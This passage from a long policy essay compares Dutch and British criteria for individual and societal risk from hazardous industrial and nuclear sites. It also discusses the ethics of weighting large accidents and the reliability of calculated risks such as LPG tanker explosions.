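| | Individual risk | Societal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1 in a million a year, a legal maximum for most homes, schools and hospitals | no national maximum, but authorities must take account of the chance that ten or more people die |
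| Britain | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, a guideline | 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, a guideline that HSE has been reluctant to enforce on its own |

### The Dutch limit for homes and schools

Dutch authorities must observe the location-based limit of 1 in a million a year when they grant a permit or plan new buildings. The limit protects two classes of building. The first is for people who would struggle to get themselves to safety. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, an explanation of the rules by the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), gives hospitals, care homes and primary schools as examples. The second class, according to the text in the Gemeenteblad, includes most homes, buildings where many people spend much of the day, and sites for large events.

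For a third class of buildings, which includes scattered houses, 1 in a million is only a standard value that an authority may exceed if it gives reasons. A family in an isolated farmhouse therefore has weaker protection than a family in a street of houses with the same risk. This is a problem for the equity argument, because if each person has a separate claim to safety, the number of neighbours should make no difference.

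The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*), in force since 1 January 2024, did not change the location-based limit. Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on environmental and planning law, describes this limit as the basic level of protection under both the old and new rules.

### What happened to the Dutch F-N line

The Act did change the treatment of societal risk. Under the old rules, the authority compared a site's calculated F-N curve with the line 0.001/N². This line was an orientation value, so the authority could approve a site above it but had to justify the decision. The new rules do not prescribe the curve, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains. The authority must still take account of the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. To do so, it can calculate the societal risk itself, ask the applicant to calculate it, or use "attention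 areas".

An attention area marks how far a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people even inside an ordinary building. The government introduced these areas after an evaluation of the old policy. According to NIPV, the evaluation concluded that the F-N curve and its vocabulary did not fit the way administrators and citizens see risk. In Rijksoverheid's letter to parliament *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), the responsible minister credited the risk-based policy with helping to limit the number of large accidents, but wanted planners to think about safety earlier, while still deciding what to build near a hazard.

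Municipalities can also require stronger buildings in parts of the fire and explosion areas, and must do so for hospitals, primary schools and other buildings in the most protected class. Omgevingsweb says this better protects people who cannot easily escape. It also says attention areas make the authority's decision less technical, although the authority must still weigh the societal risk and account for the result.

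An authority that relied on these tools alone could miss that the plant on the coast exceeds the old line. Its toxic cloud kills 110 people once in 100,000 years, so the chance of ten or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, exactly what the old line allowed. That chance would be the same if the cloud killed 11 people or 1,100. The 2004 decree in the Staatsblad defined societal risk by the chances of at least 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths, and the plant's chance of at least 100 deaths is a hundred times what the old line allowed.

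By contrast, the map of attention areas would show that the cloud reaches all 220 residents, but not how often the vessel is expected to burst. Because the areas are based on effects, they would be much the same if the vessel burst half as often. An official could count the people in each area and still not know how often accidents of each size happen.

Some authorities have kept the line. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Bijlage overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* compares the old and new policy rules of the province, which includes the port of Rotterdam. The new rules define societal risk themselves and set an orientation value, whereas the old ones only referred to the national definition. The line's status in the Netherlands therefore now depends partly on where a plant is.

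### British guidelines under a general duty

British law on chemical plants contains neither number. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as a duty to reduce risks to ALARP. An operator therefore breaks the law by leaving out a reasonably practicable measure, even if the plant's calculated risk is well within HSE's limits.

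The numbers matter when operators and inspectors discuss what is practicable. *Risk tolerability targets* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) explains that companies set their own criteria, but usually have to show that these are at least as strict as the ones HSE published in 2001. Stanley and colleagues, who advise chemical companies, often find mistakes. Some engineers assume, for example, that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, an accident that kills ten people may happen only once in a million years. This assumption turns an individual limit into an F-N line of 0.00001/N, which is a thousand times stricter than HSE's line at slope 1.

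In its guidance on ALARP decisions, now withdrawn, HSE treated the two limits differently. If an individual risk was intolerable, the operator had to reduce it almost regardless of cost. For societal risk, HSE wrote that its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". It asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and hoped for larger improvements when companies could replace worn-out equipment with something less dangerous. HSE also called the top region of societal risk "uncomfortably high" in the guidance, although its 2001 criterion had called such a risk intolerable.

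This policy is hard to reconcile with the view of HSE's own technical advisory group on societal risk. Stanley and colleagues report the group's conclusion that an operator may not have shown compliance with the law if it ignores societal risk when an accident could harm several people. Stanley and colleagues add that the same is true of an operator that considers only societal risk when an accident would mainly harm one person. The two positions are compatible only if inspectors may require an operator to assess the danger to a crowd but may not require it to reduce the risk because of that danger alone.

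HSE's guidance was more helpful on how much operators should spend. In the tolerable region, an operator could refuse a measure only if its cost exceeded its benefit by a factor of at least 1, and HSE suggested 10 as an upper value. At a factor of 10, the thicker gas vessel, with a safety gain of £33,000, would justify spending at most £330,000, far less than the £5 million at which refusal was easy to defend. HSE admitted that it was unclear how the factor should rise between 1 and 10. It also let inspectors use a higher factor near hospitals, or where many children or elderly people lived, because people there are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable.

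HSE has also withdrawn a companion document, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. An industry forum has drafted its own guidance on assessing harm to people from major accidents. Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* gives the reasons as a lack of published good practice and inconsistency between industries and between inspectors. CATCH (2025), a British industry network, invited comments on the draft until 27 February 2026 and said the guidance was meant for more than 700 operators.

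### Advice on building near a site

HSE also advises local authorities on proposals to build near hazardous sites. It draws three zones around each site, based on the yearly chance that a person there receives a dangerous dose, which kills about 1% of those exposed. O'Donnell gives the boundaries as 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. HSE combines the zone with the sensitivity of the development:

| Development | Inner zone (above 10 in a million) | Middle zone (1 to 10) | Outer zone (0.3 to 1) |
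|---|---|---|---|
| Small workplaces | does not advise against | does not advise against | does not advise against |
| Ordinary homes | advises against | does not advise against | does not advise against |
| Smaller schools, large housing estates | advises against | advises against | does not advise against |
| Large schools and hospitals | advises against | advises against | advises against |

The local authority makes the decision and may weigh HSE's advice against other considerations, such as the need for housing. O'Donnell explains that HSE assumes the operator has already taken all reasonably practicable measures, and treats distance as extra protection in case those measures fail. A warning from HSE therefore does not imply that the operator has done anything wrong.

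The zones can be larger than the current danger warrants, because operators need official consent to hold hazardous substances and HSE has to assume that a site holds the full quantity allowed. If a company stored only a tenth of its permitted chlorine, its neighbours would face the same building restrictions as if it stored the full amount. O'Donnell notes that companies may be reluctant to give up unused allowances, because these let them expand or change production later.

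### The sites above HSE's societal criterion

HSE estimated that about 50 British sites exceeded its societal criterion, counting people harmed rather than killed. In 2007 the government consulted the public on whether to use societal risk in safety and planning decisions. According to Stanley and colleagues, a large majority of respondents wanted HSE to consider it in both controls on the sites and planning advice.

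HSE then tested how this might work in trials with three local authorities, covering seven sites. O'Donnell reports that HSE calculated societal risk for the present population and for the population expected if local plans went ahead. HSE considered three F-N lines with slope 1, which divided the graph into four bands. If a site's curve was far above the top line, HSE would advise firmly against more building. The advice would cover land up to twice as far from the site as existing advice does, because a large development could add to societal risk even where each person's risk was low.

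The project faced competing aims. A group from several government departments wanted to protect residents, but also to use land productively and help industry compete, which stricter advice could make harder. HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11 if the other departments agreed. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues wrote that there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning, although in their experience authorities sometimes considered it for schools and hospitals. They also reported that the chemical industry worried strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad.

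### The review of British nuclear limits

Britain generally relies on guidelines, but for radiation the law limits the yearly dose from work with radiation to 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. On HSE's estimate of the cancer risk per millisievert, these doses carry risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000. The first equals HSE's limit for workers, and the second is half its maximum for the public.

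ONR's inspectors also use nine numerical targets, each with an upper level and a lower objective. The government commissioned the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The review criticises the lower objectives in particular. ONR calculates the objective for a member of the public by dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year by the risk per millisievert. This gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight.

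ONR describes this figure as the point beyond which its inspectors need not pursue further reductions, though the operator still has a legal duty to go lower if that is reasonably practicable. According to the taskforce, companies treat the figure as a requirement, and the resulting designs cost more without any meaningful benefit to health. The taskforce also points out that ONR lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had hardly changed. An operator that improves its performance can therefore end up with a stricter target.

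The taskforce's comparison with everyday radiation is less persuasive. The taskforce notes that the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, well over a hundred times ONR's objective. But on the same assumption about cancer, that dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's maximum for the public. Most of the dose comes from natural sources that people can do little about, or from medical procedures that benefit them, so it is a poor guide to what they should accept from a power station. The international recommendation for planning a single source is more relevant. It is at most 0.3 millisieverts a year for the public, 15 times ONR's objective.

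The taskforce made three proposals that bear on the limits:

- The government should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. It should also direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to.
- Regulators should review all their numerical targets. The taskforce conceded that some of these reflect the societal risk of large accidents, but wanted them reviewed too.
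- The law should stop asking whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate, and ask what is proportionate. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* says that this test is substantively identical to one the law firm had submitted.

The first proposal would make the 1-in-a-million level a point at which an operator can normally stop reducing risk, and inspectors would need a strong reason to ask for more.

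The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle, but its detailed plan was more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies the terms "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". It ruled out changing HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the model that links dose to cancer. It also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The courts' interpretation would presumably still apply to chemical plants, so the two industries could end up with different tests for the same kind of safety measure.

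The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late and that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress. ONR had already begun to revise the principles that contain its targets. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) says that the panel's findings will inform the revision, which ONR expected to publish in December.

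In August 2026, barristers at 39 Essex Chambers thought, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, that none of ONR's changes so far amounted to a radical reset. They expected some risks that might currently stop a licence application to become acceptable under the larger reforms.

### The same plant under both systems

The plant on the coast passes both British limits. The nearest residents' risk is about a seventh of the maximum for the public, and the toxic cloud is well within HSE's societal criterion. The operator would still have to show that the risks were ALARP, and might have to buy the thicker vessel.

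In the Netherlands, the risk to the nearest residents is 15 times the location-based limit for homes, and the risk to the people further away is five times the limit. This would be enough to prevent the authority from permitting the plant beside these houses. The plant also fails the old F-N line, but an authority that still uses that line would only have to justify approving a plant that fails it.

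Ale found in 2005 that the two countries had very similar land use and levels of risk, which is surprising given how differently they would judge this plant. British planning advice may explain part of the similarity. Suppose the plant was already there and a developer wanted to build the houses. The fire and the cloud would each give the nearest 20 residents at least a dangerous dose, with a combined frequency of 110 in a million a year. That is 11 times the frequency at the boundary of HSE's inner zone, so HSE would advise against those homes. The other 200 people would live on that boundary, at 10 in a million a year, and HSE would advise against an estate of that size even in the middle zone. If the local authority followed the advice, the land would stay empty, as it would in the Netherlands.

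HSE's planning boundary is also closer to the Dutch limit than it looks. People on the edge of the inner zone have a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of receiving a dangerous dose or worse. Between 1% and nearly all of those who received such a dose would die, depending on its severity, so the yearly risk of death at the boundary is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The Dutch limit of 1 in a million is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

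The countries differ more over existing homes next to existing plants. British planning advice comes too late for those residents, who have to rely on ALARP and the much higher British maximum.

Even if land use and typical risks are similar in the two countries, a few sites can also be very dangerous. The old Dutch line allowed an accident with 50 deaths once in 2.5 million years. About 50 British sites are above HSE's criterion, and each would exceed the Dutch line by a factor of more than 500 if everyone harmed in such an accident died. If only a fifth of them died, the factor would still be more than 20.

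## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

The Dutch slope of 2 is reasonable only if 100 deaths in one accident are much worse than 100 deaths spread across ten smaller ones. Its supporters appeal to the public's aversion to large accidents, so their argument depends on whether the public has this aversion and whether it is a good guide to policy.

### Equal risks and a wider spread of deaths

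Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that aversion to large accidents conflicts with a preference for equal risks. Suppose two people have independent risks of dying this year that add up to 2%. Either one person bears all of the risk, or each bears 1%.

| | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0% | 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 1% each | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |

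Expected deaths are 0.02 in both cases, but sharing the risk makes it more likely that both people die and more likely that neither does.

This holds for any two independent risks p₁ and p₂ with a fixed sum:

chance that both die = p₁p₂

chance that neither dies = 1 − (p₁ + p₂) + p₁p₂

Since the sum of the two risks is fixed, the chances of zero, one and two deaths depend only on p₁p₂, which is largest when the risks are equal. Making the risks more equal therefore makes exactly one death less likely, and both zero deaths and two deaths more likely.

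Now suppose an official judges policies only by the number of deaths. Let u(1) be the badness of one death and u(2) the badness of two. Sharing the risk equally removes a 0.02% chance of one death and adds a 0.01% chance of two, so the official will prefer it only if u(2) is less than twice u(1). Aversion to large accidents means u(2) is more than twice u(1). If the badness of n deaths is n^α, a preference for equal risks requires α below 1 and aversion to large accidents requires α above 1. With α = 2, the expected badness is 0.02 in the unequal case and 0.0202 in the equal case, so the official would put the whole risk on one person.

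The conflict hardly matters in practice if risks are independent and very low. If one person's risk of 2 in a million were instead split equally between the two people, the chance of both dying would rise from zero to one in a trillion. Regulators can also avoid the conflict by not relying on a single function of the death toll. A limit on individual risk stops them from concentrating the risk on one person, whatever the slope of the F-N line.

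Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, objects to expected utility theory, on which the proof relies. Imagine 1,000 people who each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and another 1,000 who face the same chance of all being killed by a single event. Someone might think the second group worse off because a single chance event decides everyone's fate. Expected utility theory excludes this reason because it assigns value only to outcomes, not to how the odds arise. Linnerooth-Bayer argues that a person can therefore want equal risks and also dislike collective ones without being irrational. This is a fair defence of the person, but it gives little support to a steeper F-N line, because someone who dislikes collective risks would object in the same way to an event that would kill only a few of the people exposed to it.

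### Risks with a common cause

Keeney assumed independence, but the neighbours of a chemical plant may all die in the same toxic cloud. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended the result to risks that are correlated. For two people:

chance that both die = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is zero if the risks are independent, positive if the two people tend to die together, and negative if one person's death makes the other's less likely. Making the risks more equal widens the spread of deaths only if it raises the chance that both people die. Bernard and colleagues show that it always does so if ρ stays the same or rises. If ρ falls far enough, the spread can narrow.

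The two people with a 1% risk each show how much depends on the correlation:

| 1% each | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same accident | 1% | 0 | 99% |
| Independent | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
| Never in the same accident | 0 | 2% | 98% |

The last row could describe two houses on opposite sides of a plant, if the wind can carry gas to only one of them. The distribution of deaths is the same as when one person bears the whole 2%, so sharing the risk equally doesn't make two deaths any more likely.

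Spreading risk more equally can even make the largest accident smaller. Suppose a gas vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year, and a burst would kill all 100 people in the village to its east but nobody in the village of 100 to its west. The operator replaces it with two smaller vessels, one near each village. Each has the same chance of bursting, and a burst would kill half the people in the nearest village. Everyone's risk of death is now 1 in 20,000 a year. The expected number of deaths is still 0.01 a year, but the largest single accident kills 50 people instead of 100.

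*When lives are in your hands* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues, 1990) concluded that a decision maker can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, making risks equal and avoiding catastrophes. The two villages show that this is too pessimistic, because the change makes risks more equal and the worst accident smaller without increasing expected deaths.

Other changes make risks more equal and disasters more likely. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It might reduce the differences in risk between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could make all the cars crash on the same day.

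With more than two people, the correlation between every pair is not enough to predict the result. In one example by Bernard and colleagues, no two of three people's risks are correlated, either before or after two of them share their risk more equally. The variance of the number of deaths rises from 5/8 to 6/8, yet the chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero. An analyst therefore must work out who would die together in each accident, as for an F-N curve.

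### What people choose

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested Keeney's conflict by asking people to choose between two risks to a group of 100. In the first, one person, not yet identified, will certainly die. In the second, each person has an independent 1-in-100 chance of dying. Both options have one expected death. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of such studies, report that 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

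Hammerton and colleagues described most of their respondents as averse to catastrophe. In this literature, the term means preferring a narrower spread of deaths with the same average, whether or not the choice involves a disaster. In their gamble, the chance of two or more deaths was 26%, but the chance of ten or more was below 1 in 10 million, so we can learn little from the answers about accidents that kill hundreds.

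Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Three show aversion to catastrophe, three are mixed, and 13 show a willingness to accept a wider spread in the number of deaths.

Some of the 13 are weaker evidence than they look. Keller and Sarin asked people to imagine 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease. Giving everyone the same small dose of serum would reduce each person's risk to 10%. Giving a double dose to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have ten expected deaths, and all but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Equal doses produce a slightly wider spread in the number of deaths, but hardly anyone could have chosen them for that reason, because the standard deviation is 3.00 instead of 2.96. Participants also said which option was fairer,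 and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

Wording can reverse which option people prefer. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one, 400 would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. Druckman later described both programmes in terms of both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

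Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people more directly whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. When the respondents had to allocate a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

Rheinberger found a similar attitude to road accidents. He estimated an α of 0.84 from people's choices between safety policies. With that exponent, an accident that kills 100 people is only about 48 times as bad as one that kills a single person.

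Officials may weigh large accidents differently from the public. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent small accidents, 40% large ones, and the rest had no preference. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion to large accidents among 22 senior French administrators. Rheinberger and Treich caution, however, that these administrators were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints on their decisions in mind.

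The type of hazard may matter too. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to large accidents when they asked people about electricity generation, including nuclear accidents that could kill thousands. Participants considered how many people an accident would kill, not its probability. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people react differently to a rare nuclear accident, over which they have little control, than to the everyday danger of the roads.

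None of this shows that the slope should be *below* 1. One explanation for the results is that people become numb to large numbers, but being unable to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000 is not a reason to care less about the other 900. Participants in Rheinberger's study also said that planners should answer for repeated small accidents, but excused rare large ones as chance, which is a judgement about blame rather than about how bad the accidents are.

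The studies weaken HSE's 1992 claim that society is known to be averse to large accidents, at least if the claim is about deaths alone. But the choices in them were hypothetical, and participants usually had to ignore the wider consequences of their decisions, so the studies cannot show whether evacuations or political upheaval would justify a steeper line.

Political decisions can also be much more cautious than the survey answers. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a proposal to build a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. Consultants found the site very safe, but mentioned that an extremely improbable series of events could kill up to 70,000 people. That number led to a requirement to build the terminal away from any city. An F-N line of any slope would have allowed such an accident if it was rare enough, so the decision is better evidence for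 a ban on the largest accidents than for slope 2.

### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths can represent an accident's effect on society. Part of their reason is that accidents signal future trouble, because people who learn of an accident also learn something about how dangerous the technology is.

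Such a signal can be strong. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a new type of reactor would average one serious accident per reactor every 100,000 years, and a 10% chance that they have missed a flaw and the true figure is one every 1,000 years. Fifty of these reactors are running, and one has an accident in the first year. The accident was 100 times more likely if the flaw exists, so the probability of a flaw rises from 10% to about 92%. The expected frequency of further accidents across the fleet rises about eightfold, from one every 180 years to one every 22.

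This calculation does not include the death toll. An accident that killed nobody would be just as alarming if it revealed the same flaw, which helps to explain why Three Mile Island had such large effects. A train crash that killed 50 people might reveal nothing new, because engineers already know from the railways' long record roughly how often trains crash.

This counts equally against slope 1 and slope 2 as measures of social impact. Regulators who want to limit alarming surprises need to consider how well engineers understand a technology, as well as how many people it could kill.

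It is less clear that regulators should treat a signal as a harm. The flaw in the reactors was there before the accident, and discovering it lets engineers correct it. If public alarm leads to a justified shutdown, the cost is due to the flaw. The accident is responsible for the extra harm only if people overreact or if it destroys trust in safe plants.

Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) models the direct impact of deaths on people separately from their indirect impact on society. An official could then count every death equally and still give extra weight to an accident that would make a country abandon an industry. The official would have to defend that extra weight with evidence about the industry, whereas people can use a general exponent without such evidence.

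### Fairness before and after the event

There may be an ethical reason to prefer one slope even if the public has no settled view. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the difference with the economist Peter Diamond's example of a coin toss that decides the fate of two people, here called Ann and Ben.

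| | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | both live | both die | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery | Ben dies | Ann dies | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed victim | Ben dies | Ben dies | 0% | 100% |

All three have one expected death, so someone who wants only to save the most lives is indifferent between them. Someone who cares about fairness before the event objects to the fixed victim, because Ben has no chance. Someone who cares about fairness after the event prefers the shared fate, because it never leaves one person alive and the other dead. A person averse to large accidents ranks the shared fate last.

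A regulator who wants to save the most lives would use a slope of 1, which gives every death the same weight. A strong argument against steeper slopes is that they can treat very different risks as equal. If the badness of an accident is the square of its death toll, a plant with a 1-in-a-million chance a year of killing a whole town of 10,000 people has an expected badness of 100 a year. So do 100 separate accidents a year that each kill one person in another town of 10,000. An official who accepted this measure would consider the two towns equally badly off, although everyone in the second town is 10,000 times more likely to die.

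Linnerooth-Bayer replies that governments do not maximise survival anywhere else. Almost all public spending could have gone on extending lives, so a rule against any other aim would prohibit most of what governments do. This is a good reason to let officials consider things other than deaths, but they still have to say what is gained by accepting the extra deaths in the second town.

Fairness before the event implies nothing about the slope. Ann and Ben face equal risks in both the shared fate and the lottery, so this principle gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. It belongs in the individual limit. Hansson (2000) argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* that officials must justify exposing each particular person to a risk, not just show that the total risk is acceptable. On this view, Ben's complaint about being the fixed victim is the same whether he would die alone or with 100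 others.

Fairness after the event implies a slope *below* 1. Thomas Schelling, another economist, described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that none does. Each person's risk is 25% either way, and Schelling thought society should let them fly together because this nearly eliminates bereavement.

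The argument is persuasive for a family, but much less so for a town, where the victims of a disaster leave relatives elsewhere. Following it can also lead to options that everyone at risk would reject. If the chance of both dying in the shared fate rose to 51%, Ann and Ben would each prefer the lottery, where the risk is 50%, but an official who cared enough about equal outcomes would still choose the shared fate. A steep slope has the same fault in the opposite direction, as the example of the two towns shows.

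The case for a slope above 1 must therefore rest on consequences other than the deaths. Rheinberger and Treich note that the US president and vice-president do not travel together. If both died in one crash, their families might mourn no more than if they died in separate crashes, but the country would lose both leaders at once.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies similar reasoning to much larger losses. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would deal with the first before the others. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

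It is plausible that one large accident is worse than many small ones, because a country can recover from 200 deaths and might never recover from 200 million. But this argument supports a limit line that becomes steeper only when an accident threatens a society's ability to recover. The Dutch line has slope 2 starting at ten deaths, and the argument gives very little reason for that slope in accidents so small.

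## Whether calculated risks are reliable enough to enforce

Inspectors have to rely on a calculated figure to enforce either limit. If that figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, a plant may pass or fail because of what the analyst assumed. Critics therefore think regulators who set numerical limits expect more precision than risk analysis can give. HSE conceded much of this in 1992, when it wrote that an estimate of 1 in a million for a serious nuclear failure gives only an order of magnitude and that nobody should take it literally.

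### Exploding tankers at filling stations

The most detailed Dutch criticism came in 2010 from the Hazardous Substances Council, a government advisory body. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) explains that the Council tested the official calculation method on one accident scenario, the explosion of a road tanker delivering LPG to a filling station.

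A tanker carries LPG as a liquid under pressure. If the tank suddenly breaks open, the liquid boils almost at once and the vapour expands violently. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE). If the vapour ignites, it forms a fireball. This accident determines how far homes have to be from a filling station.

To estimate how often it happens, analysts multiply the number of deliveries by the time each one takes and by the chance of an explosion per unit of time. The Council varied the result for a station that receives 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year from tankers without heat-resistant coating:

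| Assumed chance of an explosion during unloading | Distance from the filling point to the 1-in-a-million contour |
|---|---|
| official value | 50 metres |
| 50% higher | 100 metres |
| ten times higher | 190 metres |

The contour moves so far because the risk falls slowly with distance. At 100 metres, the risk reaches 1 in a million if explosions are 50% more frequent, so at the official frequency it must be at least two-thirds of that. A family at 100 metres would have only a slightly lower risk than a family at 50 metres, but the limit would protect only one of them. The position of the contour is therefore much less certain than the risk at any one house.

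The Council also compared three dose-response formulas (probit functions) for heat, using the example of a 26.7-tonne tanker that explodes in a fire. Under the formula in the Dutch software, at least half of those exposed within 200 metres would die. That distance was 130 metres under HSE's formula and 70 metres under one from Lees's engineering handbook, so the largest area was about eight times the smallest.

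The Dutch method used a larger radius for harm from heat than HSE did, but a lower frequency of BLEVEs. HSE assumed that a fixed tank would have a BLEVE once in 100,000 years, which was 40 to 140 times the Dutch frequency. The difference in frequency has a much larger effect on the calculated risk. If homes were spread evenly around the tank, using the Dutch radius instead of HSE's would multiply the expected deaths by about 2.4, while using HSE's frequency instead of the Dutch one would multiply them by at least 40.

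After a long investigation, the Council traced the Dutch frequency to three studies of pressure vessels from 1969, 1974 and 1975, which mainly covered steam vessels. Vessels in the chemical industry carry different loads and suffer more from contamination and corrosion, and manufacturing and inspection standards have changed since then. The study of the industrial area around Rotterdam, published in 1982, then cut the failure rate by a factor of at least ten without a thorough explanation. Later Dutch reports kept the lower figure, although Britain had more recent data.

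### One program for the whole country

The Netherlands had a practical reason to prescribe such figures. RIVM's official manual, *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018), says that RIVM once asked several consultancies to run calculations with the same standard method to see whether their results would agree. According to van Xanten and colleagues, the results could differ dramatically. The consultants had to decide how to represent the installation and which values to use, and the software packages also used different models.

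The limit for homes binds Dutch authorities, so these differences could decide whether a company got its permit. The government thought permits should not depend on the choice of model or an expert's judgement, so in 2006 it prescribed a single software package, Safeti-NL, and fixed most of the inputs. For the fireball, an analyst can now vary only its volume and the pressure at which the tank's safety valve opens.

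Two analysts studying the same site should now get nearly the same answer. But van Xanten and colleagues call this robustness "artificially high", because it comes from a rule against changing the inputs. The true frequency of explosions is as uncertain as before, and officials cannot see that uncertainty from a single contour on a map. Fixed inputs also spread any error to the whole country. If the official failure rate for pressure vessels is ten times too low, it is too low at every site that uses it, so the errors cannot average out.

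Another drawback is that many safety measures don't change the calculated risk. The method uses one failure rate for pressure vessels, whether they contain steam, LPG or chlorine. It ignores the operator's expertise, safety management and emergency measures, and assumes that people of any age escape from the heat within 20 seconds. At the plant on the coast, the thicker gas vessel would burst half as often, but an analyst required to use the standard rate would calculate no benefit from it. Inspectors who want to know whether a measure is worth its cost need a different calculation.

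Risk calculations were sometimes kept consistent with earlier ones at the expense of physical accuracy. The chance that escaping gas ignites at once depends on what broke the tank, because a fire under the tank will always ignite the gas, while a collision may not. The Dutch method instead made this chance depend on the amount of gas released. According to its manual, this kept the results in line with earlier calculations.

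Calculated risks can change when the software does. RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024) describes a test of a new version planned for January 2025. The risk contours grew at 19 of the 59 companies sampled, and one vulnerable building moved inside a 1-in-a-million contour although nothing had changed at the site. The supplier had agreed to keep changes in contour area below 10% in its test cases, except when correcting a bug. This limit protects planners from surprises but doesn't make the contours more accurate.

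### How errors affect each limit

Both measures depend on the same failure rates and physical models, but some mistakes affect one more than the other. To calculate individual risk, an analyst has to know where the harm will occur. Suppose identical villages surround a plant, and the analyst is wrong about how often the wind blows in each direction. The individual risks in the villages will be wrong, but the F-N curve will still be right, because the cloud kills the same number of people whichever village it reaches.

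People's habits also affect calculated societal risk. The Dutch method calculates individual risk for a person assumed to be always present, so habits don't change it, but to draw an F-N curve the analyst has to estimate how many people are there at different times.

The steeper the limit line, the more an error in the estimated number of deaths changes the permitted frequency. If an analyst underestimates the deaths by a factor of k, a line with slope α will permit the accident k^α times too often. If homes were spread evenly around the filling station, the largest of the circles from the three dose-response formulas would contain about eight times as many people as the smallest. Choosing between those two formulas would change the permitted frequency about eightfold with slope 1 and about 67-fold with slope 2.

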